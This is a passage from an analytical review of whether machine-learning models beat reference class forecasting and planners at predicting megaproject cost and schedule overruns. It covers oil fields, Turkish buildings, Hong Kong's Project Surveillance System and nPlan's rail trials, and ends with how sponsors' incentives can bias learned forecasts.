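This is the best evidence that learned models can improve on RCF for megaproject costs, but it is hard to assess. Neither the article's abstract nor Cantarelli and colleagues' summary reports the number of projects, the size of the errors or how Natarajan separated test projects from training projects. They also don't establish that every input was available at approval. "Significantly" could mean that the improvement was large, or only that it was unlikely to be due to chance.

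The choice of forecast target also matters. Natarajan found that overruns had a fat tail, and in such a distribution the most likely overrun is usually well below the average. A model could therefore forecast the most likely overrun accurately and still leave a funder short of money. For a funder who budgets at P80, comparing the two methods' P80 forecasts would be more useful.

Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, report a negative result and describe their test in much more detail. They compared forecasts of oil production, not construction cost, with actual production at 71 oil fields on the Norwegian continental shelf. The fields began producing between 1995 and 2020, and almost all were megaprojects. Each field's operator (the company that runs it) had given the authorities a P10, a mean and a P90 forecast at about the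 time it decided to invest.

An optimistic production forecast is one that is too high. Output should fall below the P10 forecast only one time in ten, but by the end of the second forecast year, more than 70 per cent of the fields had produced less than their P10, and average output was about 60 per cent of the mean forecast. Over the first four years, output was worth about 31 per cent less than forecast, after discounting later production and assuming constant oil prices. Late starts accounted for about 7 of those 31 percentage points, and low output after the start for the other 24.

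Nesvold and Bratvold then asked whether facts about a field could predict how wrong its forecast would be. They used 16 features, including the year of the decision, recent oil prices, water depth, reservoir quality and complexity, and the number of test wells. They tested the models by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the fields into ten groups, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating this until every group had been used for testing.

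| What the models predicted, after four years | Late starts included? | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether output was below the P10 forecast | No | Random forest, support vector machine, naive Bayes | All worse than the baseline |
| Whether the forecast scored badly for error and width of range | Yes | Random forest, support vector machine, naive Bayes | All worse than the baseline |
| Output as a share of the mean forecast | Yes | Random forest, support vector machine, partial least squares | All worse than the baseline |

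A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Naive Bayes combines probabilities as if the features were independent, and partial least squares is a form of linear regression for correlated features.

The baseline is a no-skill forecast, which always predicts the average of the training data. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). About 40 per cent of the fields had produced less than their P10 after four years. A forecaster who gave every field a 40 per cent chance would score 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so a model has to score below roughly 0.24 to show that it can tell good forecasts from bad ones.

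For output as a share of the forecast, they used the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) ÷ (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

All three models scored below 0, which means they did worse than always predicting the mean. A perfect model scores 1.

The no-skill baseline in this last test is a simple form of reference-class forecasting. It assumes that a new field will produce the same share of its forecast as past fields did on average, so it applies the same percentage correction to every field. The learned models varied that correction from field to field, which made it less accurate.

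The models failed even though some of their features contained information from after approval. The figures for oil reserves, investment and wells ran up to the fourth year of production, and this leakage should have helped the models.

Only reservoir quality looked promising by itself, with a p-value close to 0.01. But testing 16 unrelated features would produce at least one such result by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The authorities also update their descriptions of reservoir quality as a field produces oil, so these descriptions may partly reflect the outcome. Nesvold and Bratvold make a similar criticism of a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace, which linked shortfalls to oil density and the approach to exploratory drilling without testing those links on other fields.

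### A simple forecast that beat the operators

Although the learned models failed, the operators' forecasts were easy to improve. In a companion paper, *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (2022), Nesvold and Bratvold built a reference forecast from 19 abandoned Norwegian fields with complete production histories. They averaged the share of its total oil that each field had produced at each point in its life, giving more weight to fields closer in size to the new one. They then scaled this curve to the new field's expected lifetime and total volume.

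Suppose an operator expects a field to yield 100 million barrels, 30 million of them in the first four years. If similar abandoned fields had produced 22 per cent of their oil by the same point in their lives, the mean reference forecast for those years is 22 million barrels. The researchers multiplied the mean by 0.4 to get a P10 and by 1.6 to get a P90, or about 9 million and 35 million barrels here.

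Average production was very close to the reference forecast, and the forecast's range contained roughly the right share of outcomes. Nesvold and Bratvold describe the two multipliers as rough estimates from past data. If those data included the 71 fields, the range was partly based on the outcomes used to test it. That would explain some of the range's good performance, but not the accuracy of the mean forecast.

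They also corrected the operators' own forecasts, multiplying expected output in the second to fifth years by between 0.7 and 0.9. The corrected forecasts were only slightly better than the reference forecast, and using the operators' P10 and P90 as well as their mean added almost nothing. The operators' detailed models of the rock and the flow of oil therefore contributed little to forecasts of early production.

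The reference forecast still depends on the planners because it uses the operator's estimate of the total volume of oil. It corrects only how quickly the field is expected to produce that oil, so an operator who overstated the volume would raise the reference forecast too.

The corrections worked less well on later fields. When the researchers based the correction on fields that started between 1995 and 2013 and tested it on fields from 2014 to 2020, average output was well below even the corrected forecasts. Too many fields also fell below the reference forecast's P10. Ten-fold cross-validation had missed this problem because it splits the fields at random, ignoring their start dates.

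Equinor, the largest operator on the Norwegian shelf, funded the research. This is less of a concern because the findings are unflattering to operators.

### How both oil and gas results can hold

Natarajan's models forecast cost and schedule overruns, while Nesvold and Bratvold's predicted errors in production forecasts. A feature can predict a forecast's error only if the planners misjudged that feature's effect. Deep water may make a field slower to develop, but if operators allow for this correctly, water depth won't help a model correct their forecasts. Cost estimators may consistently misjudge the effect of some feature even if reservoir engineers do not.

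The available features also matter. The Norwegian data had good information on geology but none on the project team's skill, incentives or modelling methods. Nesvold and Bratvold hoped that features such as field size and year would stand in for some of these missing factors. Natarajan's models may have had more useful inputs or a more varied set of projects.

The Norwegian sample was also too small to rule out weak relationships. Only 66 fields had four years of data, and the models typically used eight features after an initial selection. An ordinary linear regression with eight features and about 60 training fields would have to explain roughly a seventh of the variation to match the baseline. Nesvold and Bratvold chose methods that lose less accuracy when there are few fields per feature, but they could still have missed a feature with a small real effect.

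Natarajan's result may also depend on how broad the reference class was. For example, boosted trees could beat a single uplift for all offshore projects just by separating fixed platforms from floating ones, and an analyst using RCF could do the same with two classes. Machine learning would then only be more convenient, unless the model also found differences that an analyst would have missed.

As Nesvold and Bratvold note, their result is consistent with Flyvbjerg's view that bias, not geology or complexity, is the root cause of poor forecasts. But selection would produce a similar pattern, because a field's size or water depth may not indicate which of the approved forecasts were too high. The test shows only that these 16 features did not identify the worst forecasts.

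An investor in an offshore field currently has good evidence for lowering the operator's early production forecast by a standard percentage. The evidence for using a model to set a different percentage for each field is much weaker, and for costs it comes mainly from Natarajan.

### Turkish buildings before and after design

Studies of ordinary public buildings have larger samples and can compare forecasts made at different stages. Bayram and Al-Jibouri's *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects’ Costs* (2016) used 420 completed buildings in Turkey, 316 to develop the forecasts and 104 to test them. It started from three kinds of conventional estimate: a standard cost per square metre, the client's detailed costing, and the contract sum. It then compared five ways of forecasting the final cost, including RCF, regression and two kinds of neural network.

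Reference class forecasting (RCF) and regression were generally the most accurate. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, RCF did best before design, when planners had only the cost per square metre. After design, when planners had detailed costings, simple linear regression and one of the neural networks, a radial basis function network, did better.

A possible reason is that RCF multiplies every estimate by the same factor, while regression can also add a fixed sum. Suppose a regression forecasts a final cost of 0.2 million plus 1.05 times the estimate. A building estimated at 1 million then gets a 25 per cent uplift, and one estimated at 10 million gets 7 per cent. This helps if small buildings overrun by a larger percentage than large ones. Before design, the estimates may be too rough to show such a pattern clearly, and a single percentage is then safer.

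The pre-design result is more relevant to approval, and the neural networks did not outperform the other methods at that stage. After design, the network had an advantage, but so did simple regression, which needs no machine learning. The projects were also ordinary buildings with hundreds of close comparisons, so conditions were better for a learned model than they would be for most megaprojects.

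More detailed planning did not necessarily produce a better estimate either. In *Cost forecasting using RCF* (2018), Bayram and Al-Jibouri studied 369 Turkish public buildings. Cantarelli and colleagues report that the detailed estimates were no more accurate than estimates based on cost per square metre, and that correcting the per-square-metre estimates with reference class forecasting improved them considerably.

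RCF was not perfectly calibrated on these buildings. *Application of Reference Class Forecasting in Turkish Public Construction Projects* (2016) calculated uplifts on the contract sum from three-quarters of the 420 buildings and tested them on the rest. The uplift for a 50 per cent chance of overrun was 4 per cent, and for a 10 per cent chance it was 44 per cent. But 65 per cent of the test buildings needed no more than the 4 per cent uplift, when about half should have. With roughly 105 test buildings, chance would seldom produce a gap that wide. The forecasts also started from contract sums, so they came too late to help with approval.

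An earlier Turkish study of 232 public projects completed between 2003 and 2011 looks more favourable to neural networks (Bayram et al., 2015). Its two networks gave costs 0.28 and 1.11 per cent above the actual ones, while the official method, based on floor area, was 28.73 per cent too high. These figures appear to be averages, so large errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Cutting every official estimate by about 22 per cent would also have brought the average close to the actual cost. Since the official estimates were too high, the study doesn't test whether a neural network can correct optimism.

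### When the inputs come from after approval

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction Models for Budget Forecast in Capital Construction* (Ghimire, Pokharel and colleagues, 2023) reports the most impressive accuracy figure, but it cannot show whether learned models beat reference classes and expert planners before approval. The study trained four models on 70 per cent of 2,288 records of New York City projects with budgets of at least $25 million, and tested them on the other 30 per cent. The best model, a single decision tree, had an R² of 0.96 and an average error of $17.55 million. Linear regression had an R² of only 0.28.

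The models used the type of project, its current phase, and the total changes to its budget and schedule since design began. When design begins, both totals are zero for every project. Projects then differ only in whether they are buildings, industrial facilities or infrastructure, so each model could give only three forecasts. Every infrastructure project in the city would get the same budget forecast, whatever its size.

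The projects were also still in design, procurement or construction, so the models predicted the budget forecast current at the time of each record rather than the final cost. That forecast is the original budget plus the changes made so far. The models' inputs already included those changes, and an official who knew the original budget could calculate the forecast by adding them to it.

Splitting the records at random into training and test data may have inflated the accuracy further. The researchers do not mention keeping all the records of one project together. If the database contained several reports on the same project, the tree could have used the exact budget change to match a test record to a training record from that project, then returned the training record's budget. The tree had no depth limit, so it could have fitted individual records exactly. This would also explain why a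 single tree did better than the random forest and the boosted trees, which usually forecast new cases more accurately.

Ghimire and colleagues recommend the model for any phase of a project, but their results do not support using it at approval. They did not compare it with reference class forecasting or the city's own estimators, so they do not show that it beats either.

### Combining planners, reference classes and models

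A funder can combine forecasts instead of choosing one. If two forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best combination weights each by the inverse of its error variance. Suppose reference class forecasting has a typical error of 40 percentage points and a learned model has one of 30. That combination gives the model a weight of 64 per cent and has a typical error of 24 points, lower than that of either forecast alone.

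But forecasts of the same project are rarely independent, because they usually start from the same base estimate. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the best combination would be about 29 points, only slightly below the learned model's. Combining methods helps most when they use different information.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe several attempts to combine reference classes with other sources of information. Bordley (2014) combined a reference class with a model-based forecast and got a lower error than with either alone, but only in simulated decisions. For industrial megaprojects, Zangeneh and McCabe (2022) adjusted a reference class forecast for risk factors drawn from three rounds of expert interviews and surveys. They reported an improvement over reference class forecasting alone. This approach lets planners supply useful details that are missing from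 the records, but it also brings their judgement back into the forecast.

Expert judgement can also compete with statistical methods. In the experiment by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, forecasts that weighted past cases by experts' judgements of similarity did better than regression models. In a study of Australian road projects by Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), risk-based estimating was more accurate than a mixture of RCF and a fixed contingency. But the sample for risk-based estimating was small, and the groups contained different types of project. These results are reasons not to dismiss planners altogether, but they don't show that planners' uncorrected estimates are reliable.

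### Forecasts from project documents

Language models could use details that the Norwegian features missed, such as an unrealistic procurement plan or a disagreement between engineers about ground conditions. In a related test from economics, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) examines how well language models predict study results from descriptions of the research. It concludes that AI forecasts have considerable scope to inform decisions, and that fuller descriptions may improve the forecasts.

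The task resembles forecasting at approval because the model is given a plan and predicts an outcome. But a model that can predict the effect of a policy or treatment in an economics experiment won't necessarily be able to estimate how far off a particular project's budget is.

A test on megaprojects would need business cases exactly as they stood at approval, and projects whose outcomes could not have been in the language model's training data. Researchers could give the model each document with and without the base estimate, to find out whether its forecast depends on the project's details or just stays close to the planners' figure. They should then compare its forecast with the base estimate plus a standard uplift, to find out whether using the several hundred pages of the business case makes the forecast more accurate.

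### The main comparisons

| Study | Sample | Comparator | Test design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan | Offshore oil and gas megaprojects; number not given in the abstract | RCF and conventional forecasts | Records of past projects; method of separating test cases not given in the abstract | Boosted trees beat RCF, and RCF beat conventional forecasts, on cost and schedule |
| Nesvold and Bratvold, learned models | 71 Norwegian oil fields, 66 of them with four years of data | Average of the training data | Ten-fold cross-validation; some inputs from after approval | No model beat the baseline in predicting errors in production forecasts |
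| Nesvold and Bratvold, reference forecast | The same 71 fields, with a reference class of 19 abandoned ones | Operators' own production forecasts | Ten-fold cross-validation, plus a test on later fields | The reference forecast beat the operators, but was too optimistic for later fields |
| Bayram and Al-Jibouri | 420 Turkish public buildings | Conventional estimates, RCF, regression and neural networks | 316 buildings for development, 104 for testing | RCF was best before design; regression and one neural network were best after it |
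| Bayram and colleagues | 232 Turkish public projects | Official estimates based on floor area | Average estimated cost against actual cost | Neural networks were closer on average, but the official estimates were too high, not too low |
| Ghimire and colleagues | 2,288 records of New York City projects | Other learned models and linear regression | Random 70/30 split; inputs include later budget changes | A decision tree had an R² of 0.96 for current budgets, which is not a test of forecasting at approval |

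## Once construction has begun, do learned models see overruns sooner than planners?

Once construction begins, forecasters can see how much of the work is finished and how much it has cost, evidence that nobody has at approval. Managers have long used a simple formula to turn those figures into a forecast of the final cost. A learned model is useful at this stage only if it beats that formula or gives an equally good warning earlier.

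### Earned value forecasting

Earned value management (EVM) compares three amounts on a given date. Planned value is the budget for the work that should be finished by then. Earned value is the budget for the work that has been finished, and actual cost is what the builders spent on it.

Suppose a railway has a budget of £1,000 million. By the end of the first year, the builders should have finished work budgeted at £200 million. They have finished work budgeted at only £160 million, and have spent £200 million on it. Spending matches the plan exactly, so a manager who looked only at the accounts would notice nothing wrong. But each pound has bought only 80 pence worth of budgeted work. The standard formula assumes that the remaining work will go the same way:

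forecast final cost = actual cost + (total budget − earned value) ÷ (earned value ÷ actual cost)

For the railway, this gives 200 + (1,000 − 160) ÷ 0.8, or £1,250 million, an overrun of 25 per cent.

The formula corrects optimism well if the planners underestimated every part of the project by about the same percentage, because the first year's work reveals the error in the rest. It works badly if the errors are in later work. If the signalling is due in the fourth year and will cost twice its budget, the first year's figures won't show it. The formula is also erratic at the start. If the first £2 million of budgeted work costs £4 million, the forecast for the whole railway doubles to £2 billion.

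A model trained on past projects could in principle improve on both points. It could learn that signalling usually overruns and that a bad first month seldom lasts. It could also learn that spending usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at the start and end and fast in the middle.

### Boosted trees against the formula

*A machine learning study to improve the reliability of project cost estimates* (Narbaev, Hazir and colleagues, 2023) tested eight forecasting methods on 1,268 progress reports from 110 completed projects, most of them in Belgian construction. The researchers trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, on three-quarters of the projects and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different random selections. They gave it only the total budget, earned value, actual cost, and the ratio of earned value to actual cost, the same figures the formula uses.

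| Average error in forecast final cost | Early (1–29% complete) | Middle (30–69%) | Late (70–95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned value formula | 17.4% | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| XGBoost | 6.5–9.7% | 6.4–8.6% | 6.2–8.3% |
| Four other learned models | about 13–18% | about 11–17% | about 11–17% |

XGBoost roughly halved the formula's error, and its early forecasts were almost as accurate as its late ones. Early accuracy is useful to managers because early warnings leave the most time to act. The four other learned models did little better than the formula, although two of them, LightGBM and CatBoost, are also boosted trees. Because these three models are so similar, the settings or the particular sample may explain part of XGBoost's gain.

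The researchers also fitted two S-shaped curves to each project. These were inaccurate early on, but their late errors of 5.6 and 6.6 per cent were as low as XGBoost's. However, the software failed to fit one of the curves to 12 of the 110 projects and the other to 25, and those projects may have been the hardest to forecast.

The formula's average late-stage error of 14 per cent is suspiciously large. Most of a project's cost is already known when it is 80 per cent complete, so the last fifth of the work would have to cost about 70 per cent more or less than expected to make the forecast total that wrong. A few strange or badly recorded projects probably dominate the average. A second measure, which gives large errors more weight, supports this explanation. On that measure, the formula's early-stage error was 54 per cent of the average budget, compared with 8 to 19 per cent for XGBoost.

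Much of XGBoost's advantage may therefore come from avoiding absurd forecasts. A manager could get some of the same benefit by averaging the formula's forecast with the original budget, but the study did not test this or report how accurate the original budgets were by themselves. The 110 projects cost 1.9 per cent more than budgeted on average, so using the budget as the forecast would have been nearly unbiased.

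Narbaev and colleagues also report that XGBoost was more accurate than the formula in 23 of 25 early-stage test projects, 25 of 27 in the middle stage and 21 of 28 in the late stage. But they counted a success whenever XGBoost's error on a project was below the formula's average error, rather than the formula's error on that project. Suppose the formula is wrong by 2 per cent on four projects and by 80 per cent on a fifth, an average of 17.6 per cent. A model that is wrong by 10 per cent on all five would be counted as more accurate every time, despite being worse on four of them.

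The 110 projects in the data had an average budget of about $2.5 million, and the largest was $62 million. The study is good evidence that a learned model can improve on the standard formula for small building projects. A megaproject has more reporting periods to learn from, but its budget also changes more often, and the training data included no projects of that size.

### Hong Kong's warning system

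Hong Kong has used automated warnings on public works since October 2018. The Development Bureau, which oversees these works, applies its Project Surveillance System (PSS) to projects that already have funding. In *AI in Action*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) examined whether artificial intelligence could predict the outcomes of such projects and identify which projects were going off track. Their data covered HK$450 billion of spending and 2,700 project-years (a five-year project counts as five).

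*Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Britain's Association for Project Management, explains how the system works. For each past project, the developers calculated the share of planned cost and of final cost that had been spent by the end of each year. For buildings, the pattern depended on whether they were taller than 150 metres, and for other projects, on whether they were planned to take more than six years. The system compares a current project's spending with this record and gives the project a coloured flag.

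| Flag | Position relative to past projects | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 30th to 70th percentile | Normal performance |
| Amber | 5th to 30th, or 70th to 95th | Heads of department review the project and take recovery action |
| Red | Below the 5th or above the 95th | Senior officials discuss it at regular meetings chaired by the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works) |

This is reference-class forecasting applied to spending over time instead of the final overrun. If current projects behave like past ones, about 10 per cent will be flagged red, 50 per cent amber and 40 per cent green. Among 500 projects, that would mean 50 red flags and 250 amber ones. The red flags are few enough for senior officials to discuss, but an amber flag means only that a project is outside the middle 40 per cent.

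According to APM, the system forecast severe overspending correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for flags assigned at random. Random flags are a very weak comparator, because managers don't choose which projects to inspect at random. The 69 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the article does not give the number of false alarms. Suppose 18 of 600 projects will overspend severely, and the system flags 12 of them. That would be valuable if it had raised 20 flags in total, but much less so if it had raised 200.

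The useful comparison would be with earned value. Commenting on the article in 2023, Ian Heptinstall pointed out that the system's variables looked much the same as those of earned value, and asked how the two compared. No answer appears below the comment.

### Forecasting the final cost from three numbers

The developers then trained a neural network to predict final costs from a project's progress, its planned duration when the government decided to invest, and the share of the approved budget spent so far. APM reports an error of ±8 per cent on "forecasted portfolio costs".

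If this is the error on the total cost of many projects, the forecasts for individual projects could be much worse. With 100 projects of equal size and independent errors of 40 per cent each, the typical error on the total is 4 per cent, because most of the errors cancel out. A treasury can plan its overall spending from an accurate total, but an official deciding which project to rescue needs accurate individual forecasts.

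A simple rule might also have forecast the total cost as accurately as the network did. Hong Kong projects come in 15 per cent under budget on average. The Development Bureau's *Overview of Hong Kong construction cost and prevailing cost management measures* (2024) covers 534 projects that settled their final accounts over ten legislative sessions. The projects had approved budgets totalling about HK$172 billion and cost about HK$153 billion. Cutting every budget by 15 per cent would have given a forecast of HK$146 billion, about 4 per cent too low. The developers tested the network on different projects, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an 8 per cent error on a portfolio's total cost is not hard to achieve in Hong Kong.

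In its summary, *AI in action* reports that the automated system was as accurate as the best human cost estimates, which is a more modest claim than the comparison with random flags. On that account, the system forecasts no better than good planners, but it can apply the same standard to hundreds of projects at once, using very little data about each.

APM also describes a project planned to take three and a half years, with an approved estimate of HK$5.2 billion. After one year, or 29 per cent of the planned time, it had spent only 1 per cent of its money. The system flagged it red for slow spending, while the project team expected to catch up later. The network forecast a final cost of HK$5.1 billion.

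The article then gives the project's budget as HK$4.0 billion. The forecast is about 28 per cent above that figure but 2 per cent below the approved HK$5.2 billion. APM does not explain why the two budget figures differ, so the case is poor evidence that the network detected a cost overrun. It is a better example of a warning about delay, though the project had spent so little that a manager could have suspected a problem without a neural network.

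Low spending alone is ambiguous because it can mean either that the work cost little or that it hasn't been done. Earned value distinguishes the two by measuring finished work, but it relies on managers to report that work honestly. In the Hong Kong example, progress was the share of planned time that had passed, which requires no judgment.

### Who made the savings?

According to an APM article, the tools save nearly €1.5 billion a year across more than 500 projects. The article appears to be by Karlene Agard, who co-wrote the white paper. Ricky Lau, who also co-wrote the white paper, is an official at the Development Bureau and by 2025 was the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works), who chairs the meetings on red flags. Both knew the system well, but neither was an independent evaluator.

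Official papers attribute savings of a similar size to a different source. The Development Bureau says its Project Strategy and Governance Office saved more than HK$190 billion from original estimates of HK$1,200 billion by scrutinising over 540 projects before they received funding. The office looks for cheaper designs, such as simpler foundations or building layouts. The Development Bureau's *Replies to supplementary written questions raised by Legislative Council Members* puts the savings at about HK$20 billion in 2023–24 and HK$11.6 billion in 2024–25, or 14 per cent of the original estimates in each year. In a question in the same document, a legislator cites HK$13 billion for 2022–23.

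At the exchange rates of the time, €1.5 billion was roughly HK$12–13 billion, so the article may have credited the warning system with savings that officials made before construction. The match could be a coincidence, but the official papers give no specific figure for savings from the warnings. Even the savings from scrutiny are reductions in estimates, and a department that expects a cut can ask for more at the start.

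The Development Bureau's *Measures to enhance and uplift the performance of public works projects* (2025) reports an average delay of about six months for projects completed in the previous five years, about a quarter shorter than five years earlier. The warning system could have contributed, but so could new forms of contract and faster building methods, and the bureau does not separate their effects. In 2025 the bureau was still developing the system, using early spending on new projects and records of more than 800 completed ones. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Recent Consultancy Projects* describes a review by the university that aimed to give hospitals their own spending curve and to account better for different types of project and contract.

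### Few overruns, but large ones

Hong Kong is an unusual place to try to correct the planning fallacy, because its approved budgets are too high on average. The Development Bureau's *Follow-up action to meeting on 13 May 2025* (2025) cites a comparison the Bureau commissioned from Flyvbjerg, which found that major public works in Hong Kong cost about 0.9 times their original estimates, compared with 1.2 times in Britain and Sweden and 1.3 times in Denmark.

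Part of the explanation is that the approved budgets include contingency and an allowance for inflation. Since September 2020, officials have also, where possible, invited tenders before asking for funding, so the budget can reflect the prices contractors offer. A system that uses these budgets as its baseline may be as useful for finding money a project won't need as for finding overruns.

The averages also come mostly from small projects. The 534 finished ones had an average budget of about HK$0.3 billion, or US$41 million. The roughly 550 projects that legislators funded over the same ten sessions averaged HK$1.8 billion, which suggests that many of the largest were still under construction. Only 16 of those 550 had needed more money, but together they needed an extra HK$57.1 billion, or about HK$3.6 billion each. Some of the others may need more before they are finished. A model trained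 on completed projects would have few examples of such large overruns.

The Tuen Mun–Chek Lap Kok Link, a road connection to the airport, shows how a large project can be left out of the overrun statistics. Lam reports in the *South China Morning Post* that legislators criticised the project for finishing two years late and HK$3.9 billion, or 12 per cent, over budget. It cost HK$36.6 billion, plus HK$5.5 billion for other expenditure. That total of HK$42.1 billion was still about 10 per cent below the approved funding of HK$46.7 billion. A warning system that used only the approved funding as its baseline could have rated the project's cost as normal.

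### British railways and nPlan

The main commercial trials in Britain have tested schedule forecasts. Network Rail (2020), the public body that owns most of the country's railway infrastructure, announced that it had tested nPlan's forecasts for individual schedule activities on the Great Western Main Line and on signalling between Salisbury and Exeter. Together the projects involved over £3 billion of spending. Network Rail said the test showed that savings of up to £30 million "could have been achieved" on the Great Western project, mainly by finding risks the team had missed.

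That wording describes a hypothetical saving. Whoever calculated it had to assume that managers would have believed the warnings and could have prevented the problems cheaply. The saving is at most 1 per cent of the two projects' combined cost. The announcement does not report how many warnings were false, or how the forecasts compared with those from the usual method. nPlan notes that the pilot won an industry award for the best use of AI in 2021, but the award does not measure forecast error.

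Network Rail planned to extend the software to 40 projects and then to all its projects by mid-2021. The Transpennine Route Upgrade went further and planned to replace its conventional analysis altogether. According to Construction Management, nPlan's other customers came to include HS2, the German railway company Deutsche Bahn and Rail Projects Victoria in Australia. These contracts show that large clients thought the forecasts worth buying. But the statements come from the vendor and its clients, and none of them compares the forecasts with actual completion dates.

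The most credible benefit of the learned model for the Transpennine upgrade is speed. Managers could run the conventional analysis monthly on individual projects, but analyses of the whole programme were three to six months apart. A problem that appeared at a random time would therefore wait one and a half to three months, on average, for the next programme-wide analysis. Running the model on each updated schedule gives an earlier warning even if the model is no more accurate than the experts, provided planners have already entered the problem in the schedule.

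nPlan's claim about bias is weaker. Construction Management quotes the company as saying that historical data and AI "nullify" the effects of optimism and other biases. A model can correct for the usual gap between plans and outcomes, but it starts from the schedule the project team wrote. If the team leaves out six months of testing, a model that forecasts only the listed activities will leave out that testing too.

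More recent work with Network Rail forecasts train delays, not construction overruns. *Dynamic Rail Schedule Delay Forecasting* (2026) is a poster on the subject. Royal Holloway's *Dr Xu Feng presented his research in Parliament* (2026) describes a system trained on four years of railway records, which might predict with 90 per cent confidence that the 17:22 from Egham to Waterloo will be seven minutes late.

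### Warnings after the decision

A forecast during construction can correct the budget, but it usually comes too late to correct the choice of project. Suppose a government approves a railway with an estimated cost of £1.0 billion and benefits of £1.3 billion, and the true cost is £1.5 billion. The government would have rejected the railway if it had had an accurate forecast at approval. But if the warning comes after the government has spent £0.4 billion, finishing the railway will cost another £1.1 billion and bring benefits of £1.3 billion. The government should then finish it, even though the whole project loses £0.2 billion.

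If the same warning came after only £0.1 billion had been spent, stopping would be better, because the remaining £1.4 billion would exceed the benefits. In this example, cancelling is the better choice only if the warning comes before spending reaches £0.2 billion. In practice the limit comes sooner, because a government that cancels would also have to compensate contractors and make the site safe.

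The red-flagged Hong Kong project had spent only 1 per cent of its budget, so the warning came early in terms of spending. But the system covers only Category A projects, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues define as those that are ready for tender and have an estimate approved by the legislature's Finance Committee. Such a system has no construction spending to analyse at earlier stages, when planners usually make their most optimistic estimates.

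Managers can still respond to a late warning by adding staff, simplifying the design, reordering the work or moving money from projects that are underspending. These responses make the warnings harder to evaluate. A forecast of an overrun will look like a false alarm if officials rescue the project and it finishes on budget, but excellent if they ignore the warning and the project overruns. Researchers therefore need to test accuracy on projects from before the system came into use and measure its benefits separately.

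One way to measure those benefits is to compare projects on either side of Hong Kong's 95th-percentile threshold. Projects just above it get the attention of the most senior officials, while those just below it go to heads of department, although the two groups' spending is nearly the same. If the projects above the threshold finished closer to budget, the senior officials' attention would be a likely reason. Only about 20 of 500 projects would fall between the 93rd and 97th percentiles, so the bureau would need several years of results.

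The records from construction can be more useful for later projects, whose sponsors have not yet committed any money. Hong Kong already uses past overruns to set cost contingencies, and the review that PolyU describes was also meant to update those figures and produce similar ones for delays. For this to work, the records must keep each project's original estimate, even after rebaselining resets the earned value calculation.

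## Do learned forecasts inherit the incentives that make human forecasts rosy?

A learned forecast can be too low for the same reasons as a planner's, even if nobody tampers with the software. The model itself gains nothing when a government approves a railway, but the people who do gain write most of the records it learns from and supply the base estimate it corrects. They often also choose the model and decide whether anyone else sees the result.

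### Records that hide the overrun

A model learns to predict whatever its developers choose as the target. It learns how far planners' estimates fell short if the target is the final cost, but it learns to imitate the planners if the target is a later estimate. Ghimire and colleagues' New York City model predicted the current budgets of unfinished projects. If the city's officials were too optimistic about the remaining work, forecasts that matched their budgets perfectly would be just as optimistic.

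The overrun a model learns depends on which budget it is measured from. Love, Ika and Pinto, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2022), describe a children's hospital in Dublin whose budget rose from an original €400 million to €1.43 billion at approval, and they put the final cost at €2.4 billion. The overrun is 500 per cent from the original budget and 68 per cent from the approved one. If a database keeps only approved budgets, a model will learn the smaller figure. A planner who then applied 68 per cent to an early estimate of €400 million would forecast about €670 million, less than a third of the final cost.

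Sponsors can also move costs out of the record. The roads that the Oslo Opera House needed became a separate project, so their cost does not appear in the opera house's overrun. Cutting the scope has a similar effect. According to Themsen, governments adopt RCF to deliver megaprojects on budget without changing their specifications or schedules. But in a model trained only on costs, a project would count as a success if it stayed within budget by delivering half of what its sponsor had promised.

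Cancelled projects often have no final cost. Suppose a government starts 50 railways. It finishes 40, which overrun by 40 per cent on average, and cancels the other 10 when their expected costs reach 150 per cent above the estimates. A model trained on the finished railways learns an average overrun of 40 per cent, but the average for all 50 is 62 per cent. Sponsors of embarrassing projects have a reason not to share their figures, but records also disappear without anyone hiding them. Park could not obtain the files of British projects from before the 2003 mandate, because the government keeps such records for only about six years after the last entry.

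### Choosing the lowest forecast

A sponsor who can't change a forecast may still be able to choose between several. Suppose five consultancies each build a model whose forecasts are right on average, with a typical error of 20 per cent. The sponsor could pick the lowest forecast and truthfully say that an unbiased model produced it. For a railway that will cost 1.4 billion, the lowest forecast would average about 1.07 billion if the models' errors were independent. Models trained on much the same records tend to make similar errors, but even with a correlation of 0.5 the lowest forecast would average about 1.17 billion.

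It is also easy to make a poor model look good. Andalib and Mills retell a demonstration in which a researcher used a table of random numbers to create a dataset with 31 observations and 30 possible explanatory variables. The researcher then used a procedure that keeps only the variables that seem to matter. It kept eight, and the resulting model had an adjusted R² of 0.85. Many megaproject datasets are about this small, so a sponsor who tries enough combinations of features could find a model that fits the past well and gives a low forecast.

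Reference class forecasting gives sponsors the same kind of choice through the reference class. Cantarelli and colleagues repeat a warning by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer that forecasters may select too few past projects, or ones that are too favourable. The promoters of the Edinburgh tram wanted to class it as standard civil engineering, which carried a smaller uplift than rail.

Sponsors' incentives can still affect which figures are used after the model has produced its forecast. A sponsor may publish the P50 and leave out the P80, or commission a forecast and use it only if it is low. Even an honest appeals process can introduce bias. Suppose a model's forecasts are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Sponsors challenge every forecast that is too high and no others, and half of those challenges bring the forecast down to the true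 cost. The forecasts will then be 4 per cent too low on average, even though each successful challenge made a forecast more accurate.

### Why past shading is correctable

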